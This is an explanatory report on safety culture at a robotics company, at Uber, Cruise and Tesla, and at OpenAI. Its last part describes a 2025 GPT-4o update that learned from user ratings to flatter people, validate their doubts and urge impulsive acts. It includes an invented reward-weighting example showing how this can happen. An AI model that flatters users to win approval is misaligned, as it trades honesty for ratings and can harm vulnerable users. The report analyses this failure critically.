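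### How hard is "twenty times the threshold of pain"?

Gruendel's most striking claims are about force. He alleges that F.02 hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", and calculates that this was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. Gizmodo and Landymore report both ratios and Kalil reports the first, but none of them gives the force in newtons, the standard unit. (Holding up a one-kilogram bag takes about 10 newtons.)

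Robot engineers use pain thresholds because some robots work so close to people that they will occasionally touch them. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that this contact should cause no more than low and tolerable strain. Depending on the risk, the limit is either the point where pressure starts to hurt or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise. DGUV's researchers set reference limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure for each area of a simple body model. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, similarly distinguishes a brief blow from sustained squeezing. The size and shape of the object touching the skin also affect the pain.

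There is therefore no single pain threshold to multiply by twenty. The limits are also deliberately low, so a robot that exceeds one might only bruise someone. Whether twenty times the limit would break a bone depends on which limit Gruendel used.

If both of his ratios describe the same blow, its force was 20 times the pain threshold and more than twice the force that fractures a skull, so the fracture force must be less than 10 times the pain threshold. If the pain threshold were 100 newtons, for example, the robot would have hit with 2,000 newtons, and the claim about skulls would hold only if a skull fractures below 1,000 newtons. An expert witness for Figure would probably start by asking which part of the body the pain threshold came from and which part of the skull the fracture figure described, since bone is thinner at the temple than at the forehead.

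The speed of the arm matters too. A hard collision works roughly like compressing a spring. If a moving part with effective mass *m* strikes at speed *v*, and the contact has stiffness *k*, its energy of motion, ½*mv*², goes into the compression and the peak force is *v*√(*mk*). With invented values of 2.5 kilograms for *m* and 100,000 newtons per metre for *k*, the peak force is 500 newtons at 1 metre per second and 2,500 newtons at 5 metres per second. Padding that cut the stiffness to a quarter would halve the force, to 1,250 newtons at the higher speed.

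Holding up the 25 kilograms that F.02 can carry takes about 245 newtons, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot weak. They can slow it down near people, but then it has to detect them reliably, and Kalil reports that Gruendel's complaint describes its presence sensing as unreliable. How dangerous F.02 is therefore depends largely on whether it could reach the tested speed in ordinary use or only because the test had switched off its normal limits. If it can fracture a skull only with those limits off, it is like many factory machines, provided that the limits work.

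The refrigerator incident matters because, if it happened as Gruendel describes, a malfunctioning robot struck violently beside an employee, outside any test. The dent in the steel door does not show how badly the same punch would injure a person's head, because sheet metal and bone respond differently to force. But a photograph of the door, a repair bill or the employee's testimony could confirm the event without a debate over biomechanics.

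To check the force claims, an outsider would need the raw measurements, the robot's speed, the part of it that struck, its software settings, and the pain and fracture values that Gruendel used. Repeating the test has become difficult because Figure melted down most of its F.02 robots in September 2026 to protect the details of its hardware. Figure 03 would not be a suitable substitute because it was redesigned for homes with a softer exterior, which changes the force of a blow. In May 2026 Adcock said that Figure would soon lease its robot for domestic use at about $600 a month, so the force that Figure 03 can exert, and how well it detects people, now matter more to the public than the strength of the F.02.

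### Retaliation is one claim, the influence of the values another

To win his case, Gruendel needs to establish that Figure dismissed him because of his complaints, not that its values influenced anyone. The order of events helps him. So does a California rule under which, according to the law firm DDG, a dismissal within 90 days of a protected complaint is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts that presumption. Press accounts differ on when he gave his warning about skulls. Landymore dates it to September, which would put it at most two days before the dismissal, while Gizmodo's account suggests he wrote to Adcock about severe injuries soon after the July tests. He may have given the warning more than once, and both dates fall well within 90 days of the dismissal.

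The best evidence on retaliation would be messages among Figure's executives. His claim would be strong if they first discussed removing him in August, in response to one of his warnings. It would be much weaker if they had decided in June to reorganise the safety team, or if managers had recorded specific failures in his work before he complained. It would also help to know whether Figure hired another safety engineer with the same duties, because a company that had really changed direction would need one less.

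Even a clear finding of retaliation would not show whether the company's values contributed to the dismissal. Executives at any company, whatever its values, might fear a lawsuit and dismiss someone who had put in writing that their conduct towards investors could look fraudulent. The values might also have affected safety without any retaliation, if managers cut the roadmap and dropped the emergency stop because they were devoted to moving fast, and later dismissed Gruendel for poor work that had nothing to do with his objections.

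Bloomberg Law reports that Gruendel blames the goal of bringing a humanoid to market quickly for the rejection of several of his proposals. He also attributes other reasons to individual managers, saying that one feared Adcock's reaction and that Edelberg disliked how a safety feature looked. Kalil adds an allegation that executives blocked several measures because they would make the robot less impressive to investors. Fear of the boss, taste and the wish to raise money can all lead managers to reject safety measures, even at a company without a "move fast" slogan. The wish to raise money is a form of production pressure that Figure would have felt whatever it wrote on its website.

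A manager citing one of the values when turning down a safety measure would be stronger evidence of their influence, as would a performance form that scored employees on each value. Figure's culture document makes such a form a real possibility. If the company did reward and fire people by its values, a safety engineer who delayed products would have scored badly on the first value. Figure could then honestly attribute his dismissal to "poor performance" even if the values had helped to cause it, so the company's denial would not count against their influence. Gruendel's July review does not fit that theory very well. He had been asking for more safety work for nine months by then, but the review praised him and mentioned his "positive mindset", and Figure gave him a raise.

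## What did investigators find at self-driving car companies?

Unlike Figure, self-driving car companies operate on public roads, and outsiders have seen their internal records after accidents. Federal investigators investigated Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. A law firm and several regulators investigated Cruise after one of its robotaxis dragged a woman along a street in 2023, and a Florida jury saw internal evidence from Tesla in 2025. None of them set out to learn whether a written company value had affected a safety decision.

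### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. Uber's self-driving car unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the Volvo with its own sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

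The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table follows the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
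| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "other" and "vehicle"; the software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
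| 0.2 | It began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

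Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking for one second because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber also limited braking to 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared), although police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road.

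Without these limits, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly, based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. With 1.2 seconds left, it was doing 43 mph (70 km/h) about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 0.92 g, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop if the brakes had reached full force at once, but real brakes take a moment. Removing only the one-second pause would have helped less, because Uber also restricted how suddenly braking could build up. Under that restriction, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph (48 km/h).

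Uber had the Volvo's built-in emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly. Engineers could solve the conflict between the two systems, given time. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes so that both systems could run together.

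### One operator instead of two

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's was suppressed, so Herzberg's safety depended on the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

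People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail, a problem known as automation complacency, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately prepared for it. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more test cars. This is the clearest link in the case between a wish to do more testing and the loss of a safeguard, though the NTSB did not say that anyone had objected.

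Uber could have used the cameras inside its cars to monitor operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors who did review it caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Managers had no record of reviewing video of the operator in the Tempe crash, and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

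The group had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests. Its head of operations was responsible for assessing that risk alongside other duties, but had no experience in safety management. The group did have a technical System Safety team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

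The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency all contributed to the crash, and were "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. It did not mention a deadline or pressure to deliver in any of its findings.

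### A manager's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group's testing operations, emailed Uber executives and lawyers about its safety problems. The technology news site The Information published the email that December. According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018) quotes another passage, in which he wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage".

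Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) reported that Miller also argued Uber could cut its fleet by 85% without slowing development. If he was right, most of the cars added risk to the public without speeding up development. That would weaken the usual defence of moving fast, which is that taking more risk leads to faster progress.

The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* also reports that Miller left the company three days after sending the email, and that Uber responded to the report by stressing its commitment to a safe return to testing. Miller's email shows that he warned people who had the power to act. Uber kept the cars on the road, but the five days between the email and the crash gave it little time to reorganise a fleet. The email alone does not show whether the executives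 rejected Miller's advice, were still considering it or had not read it.

### What Uber changed

Uber halted road tests immediately after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its cars now drove at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), down from 45 mph (72 km/h), and carried two operators. A new camera system chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision and kept Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a car with the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

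The group also created a safety department, hired experienced safety managers to run it and made its operational safety team independent of the developers. Any employee could now report a concern and request a suspension of testing. This was weaker than stop-release authority, because somebody else could refuse the request, but it gave employees a formal way to raise objections like Miller's.

The NTSB thought the changes indicated a shift in the group's approach to safety but only began to address the deficiencies. Uber expected to need until 2024 to put its whole safety management system in place. In August 2020 it also promised to publish more safety information (Laing, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, 2020).

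### What Cruise did not tell officials

General Motors (GM) owned 80% of Cruise, a robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise maintained that its car could not have avoided hitting her. The more serious failure came when the software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact and the car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

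Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators or the media. After a three-month investigation, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intentionally deceived regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise had tried to show officials a full video, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. According to the firm's report, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), "Cruise employees remained silent, failing to ensure that the regulators understood" what they probably had not seen.

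Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with the government and the public. It did not list speed, but it was mainly investigating how Cruise dealt with officials, not how quickly Cruise had put cars on the road. Cruise accepted the conclusions, so the criticisms amount to an admission by the company. The finding that Cruise had not meant to mislead anyone needs more caution, because Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it investigated.

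That finding became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had left out the dragging. Cruise made the admission under an agreement with federal prosecutors and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and California's utilities regulator $112,500. Losing its permit affected the company much more than these payments. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless operations on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. According to Fortune (2024), GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension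 a "self-inflicted wound", according to EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*.

The software engineer Dan Luu, who published a long summary of the report, thinks that the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most. On this view, Cruise's staff brought the habits of an unregulated industry into one where officials expect companies to volunteer bad news, and those habits need not come from being in a hurry.

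The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise insiders blamed a culture, led by chief executive Kyle Vogt, that put the programme's speed ahead of safety as it competed with Waymo. The same month, The Intercept reported on internal documents showing that Cruise had kept its cars on the road despite concerns that they might not take enough extra care around children. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority. Anonymous employees have reasons to blame their chief executive after a disaster, and Quinn Emanuel's report neither confirms nor rules out their explanation. The documents are stronger evidence that Cruise knew of a risk, but they don't show why it accepted that risk.

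### Tesla's radar and the Benavides verdict

Tesla reportedly counts "Move Fast" among its values. Its Autopilot and more capable Full Self-Driving systems can steer and control speed, but the driver must still watch the road. In 2021 Tesla began removing forward radar from new cars and relying on cameras instead. The Washington Post reported in 2023, citing former employees, that some engineers were dismayed and asked a former executive how to talk Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, out of it. They feared that rain or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras. Musk had argued publicly that cameras were much more precise than radar, and that it was better to improve them than to combine the two.

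If the account is accurate, Musk overruled his engineers on a safety question. But it rests on anonymous sources and describes a dispute about design. A chief executive who believed radar made the car worse could have removed it even at a company that was in no hurry.

NHTSA is now investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, which is close to the engineers' reported concern. In 2026, according to Electrek, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, the last stage before it can seek a recall. Opening an analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective. In California, Tesla avoided a halt to its sales over how it had marketed Autopilot, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

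A jury has ruled against Tesla over an earlier crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

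On 1 August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. That included $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, called the verdict the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

Tesla maintained that McGee alone was at fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. Later that month, its lawyers asked the judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed. Business groups supported the appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber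 of Commerce of the United States of America*, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed another brief for reversal in July.

The verdict is an official finding, although an appeals court could still overturn it. The jury did not have to explain its reasoning, so we can't tell from the verdict whether it blamed Tesla in part because of haste, marketing or an engineering error. The verdict is also irrelevant to the dispute over radar, because Tesla removed the sensor two years after the crash.

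### Uber's values before and after 2017

Investigators examined the values of only one of the three companies, Uber. In 2015, under its founder, Travis Kalanick, Uber adopted 14 values, including "Always Be Hustlin'" and "Toe-Stepping". *Governance Gone Wild* (2018), a Stanford case study, says the values reflected what an early employee described as Kalanick's focus on "growth above all else".

In 2017 Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate its workplace after a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described harassment and retaliation there. The firm interviewed more than 200 current and former employees and searched over 3 million documents. That June it advised Uber to drop values that people had identified as redundant or "as having been used to justify poor behavior". *Covington Recommendations re Uber* (2018) lists "Let Builders Build" and "Principled Confrontation" among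 these values. The firm did not say which values were redundant and which had served as excuses, and it did not investigate the cars. Even so, its advice is evidence that employees can use a company's written values to defend bad conduct.

Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, replaced the 14 values with eight "cultural norms" on 7 November 2017, four months before Herzberg's death. *Uber's New Cultural Norms* (Khosrowshahi, 2017) described a move from "growth at all costs" to "responsible growth". One norm was "We do the right thing. Period." Others praised "a bias for action and accountability" and "bold bets", but none of the eight mentioned safety.

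These norms had an unusual role in the self-driving group. The NTSB's factual report notes that the group had no formal safety plan and says that its safety was "guided by Uber's core values". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* pointed out the contrast between guiding safety and phrases such as "bias for action". A norm about doing the right thing doesn't specify how often a supervisor should check the cameras, and one about bold bets might discourage people from asking. But the NTSB did not report that anyone had cited a norm when making a decision, and its final report mentions the values only in passing.

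The dates also make it difficult to blame either list of values. Uber began removing the second operator in September or October 2017, under the old values, and still had only one in the car after it adopted the new norms. The decision could have come from the old culture, which a new list was unlikely to change in four months. It could equally have come from the reason Uber gave, a wish to run more cars, which a company could have under any stated values.

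After the crash, outside consultants advised the group's leaders to tell all employees that a robust safety culture was a core value. They also recommended a safety management system and a senior manager for operational safety, so no one can tell from Uber's later improvements what a change of wording alone would have achieved.

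## When were safety staff overruled or bypassed at OpenAI?

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's launch decisions comes from former employees and directors, some of whom spoke under oath, and from the company's own account of a launch it later regretted. No accident investigator has examined OpenAI's records as the NTSB examined Uber's.

### Musk's lawsuit

Several former insiders testified in the lawsuit Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission in order to make money. A win could also hinder a competitor of Musk's own AI company, xAI, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money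 to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The decision was unanimous, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). The case ended before jurors could weigh its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. They therefore made no finding about OpenAI's safety culture, though a verdict on Musk's claims about charitable trust and unjust enrichment might not have included one anyway. No court has accepted or rejected the sworn testimony from the trial.

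### GPT-4 in India

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before their first release or use in another product. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through this process, but the company had tested a version of the model on Bing users in India before the board evaluated it.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, described the episode at the trial. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her worry resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

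Microsoft decided to go ahead with the test. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it after The New Yorker published its investigation. The evidence for the test therefore includes Microsoft's admission as well as sworn testimony. OpenAI's advice against it is known only from press reports. If those reports are right, Microsoft overruled OpenAI.

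Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the deployment at the time. That would excuse Altman's silence, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the deployment. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

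The board had other reasons to doubt what Altman told it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The book draws on insiders' accounts, so this is weaker evidence than testimony.

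McCauley's testimony supports the general complaint. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns raised by OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs more support than McCauley's.

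If these accounts are accurate, the directors were bypassed rather than overruled, because they had the power to question a launch but did not know that a review had been skipped. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and McCauley then resigned.

### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony about an attempt to avoid a safety review. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

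Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

This last detail contradicts Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo also contended that Altman had falsely said it didn't need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. But he was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer isn't evidence that they were. If Murati is right, the review took place and the attempt to avoid it failed.

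Her testimony also doesn't establish whether Altman lied or misunderstood the lawyers. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board for a fuller justification for removing him. A written record of the lawyers' advice would be better evidence than either person's memory.

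Even on Murati's account, the safety board's review of the model depended on her doubting what Altman, the chief executive, had told her and being senior enough to call the general counsel. A more junior employee might have taken Altman's word for it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4o, which the company had launched that May, to meet a date set by its leaders. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. The article cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

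The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing whether a model could cause severe harm. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply them.

Lindsey Held, speaking for OpenAI, denied that it had skimped on safety work but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He considered that sufficient but said the timing had been "squeezed". Afterwards, he said, the team told itself, "Let's not do it again."

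He also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April, he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for several weeks and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

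When a launch date is fixed, a tester who finds a serious fault usually has to persuade someone to postpone the launch. The fallback removed that need because OpenAI could keep the date and change the model. But the plan would work only if the tests were long enough to reveal the fault and somebody had time to interpret the results. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the advisers who review the results, that their time would be limited.

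The claim that testing took a single week is well supported, since critics and the company's representative agree on it. The accounts of pressure and complaints come from anonymous sources, though the admission that the timing was "squeezed" partly confirms them. Managers appear to have overruled safety staff on how long to test. Nobody quoted by the Post said that safety staff had judged the model too dangerous to launch, and the employees who complained had expected it to pass.

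### Resignations and dissolved teams

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who also left that month. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 to work on preventing existential risks from AI systems far more advanced than those of the time. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

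His statement doesn't fit neatly into one grade of evidence. He made it under his own name and had held a senior position at the company, but he was not under oath, and he cited no launch that went wrong or warning that was ignored. William Saunders, a research engineer, was slightly more specific in a podcast interview, where he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had left OpenAI in February 2024, so he could not have been describing the week of GPT-4o tests.

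OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The Post said OpenAI had moved the team to other parts of the company. That could have preserved the work if the researchers had stayed, but nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers reportedly left in the following months.

Later in 2024, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which included Campbell. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them, and was particularly concerned that a few companies might control too much of the technology. The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony says both teams were dissolved at the end of 2024, but the Post had already reported in July that Superalignment had been redistributed, so the date is probably wrong for that team.

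Campbell testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. OpenAI offered members of the dissolved teams the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. According to The Mendocino Voice, she thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell acknowledged that building AGI would probably require a great deal of money, which supports Altman's explanation for the company's commercial turn. But she said a super-intelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. The Mendocino Voice reports a narrower concession, that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

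Dissolving the teams was not the same as overruling safety staff on a launch. Superalignment did research on future systems, and Campbell's team studied broad risks. No reported trial testimony suggests that either team could have blocked a product. But OpenAI lost people who might have objected to later decisions, and anyone considering long-term safety work there could see that two teams doing it had been dissolved.

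### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented case at OpenAI involves an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the company described its own mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good judgment. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

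The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

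In an invented example of how this can happen, a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and the ratings for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

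Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model in three ways. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style.

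OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written guidelines for models discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-launch checks did not test for it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The company therefore had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

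The A/B tests were poor evidence on this question because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in such a test. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the model's manner by something other than user approval.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing the update quickly limited the number of people it affected, which illustrates the argument for iterative deployment, but it could not reverse the effects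 of any advice that users had already followed.

After the episode, OpenAI said that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality would become formal reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and explain known limitations even in small updates.

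The post-mortem is stronger evidence than anything from the trial about an actual launch, because it is the company's own admission. OpenAI conceded that its decision-makers knew of a qualitative warning and chose to rely on favorable numbers instead. The testers were also model designers, so they fit the definition of safety staff only loosely. Their warning was vague, and a company that stopped every launch because something felt slightly off would release very little. A reasonable response would have been to spend a few days finding out what the testers had noticed.

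The testers faced much the same burden of proof as Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. The post-mortem does not attribute the decision to a deadline, a competitor or one of OpenAI's declared values. It is therefore good evidence that people with a justified concern can be overruled because a metric is favourable, but weak evidence that "move fast" thinking was the reason. Georgetown Law's brief places the update after several signs of haste, including a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. However, more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to test for sycophancy.

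### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for mature conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against it. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's account, as TechSpot summarised the reports, is that it dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She told the Journal that "the allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

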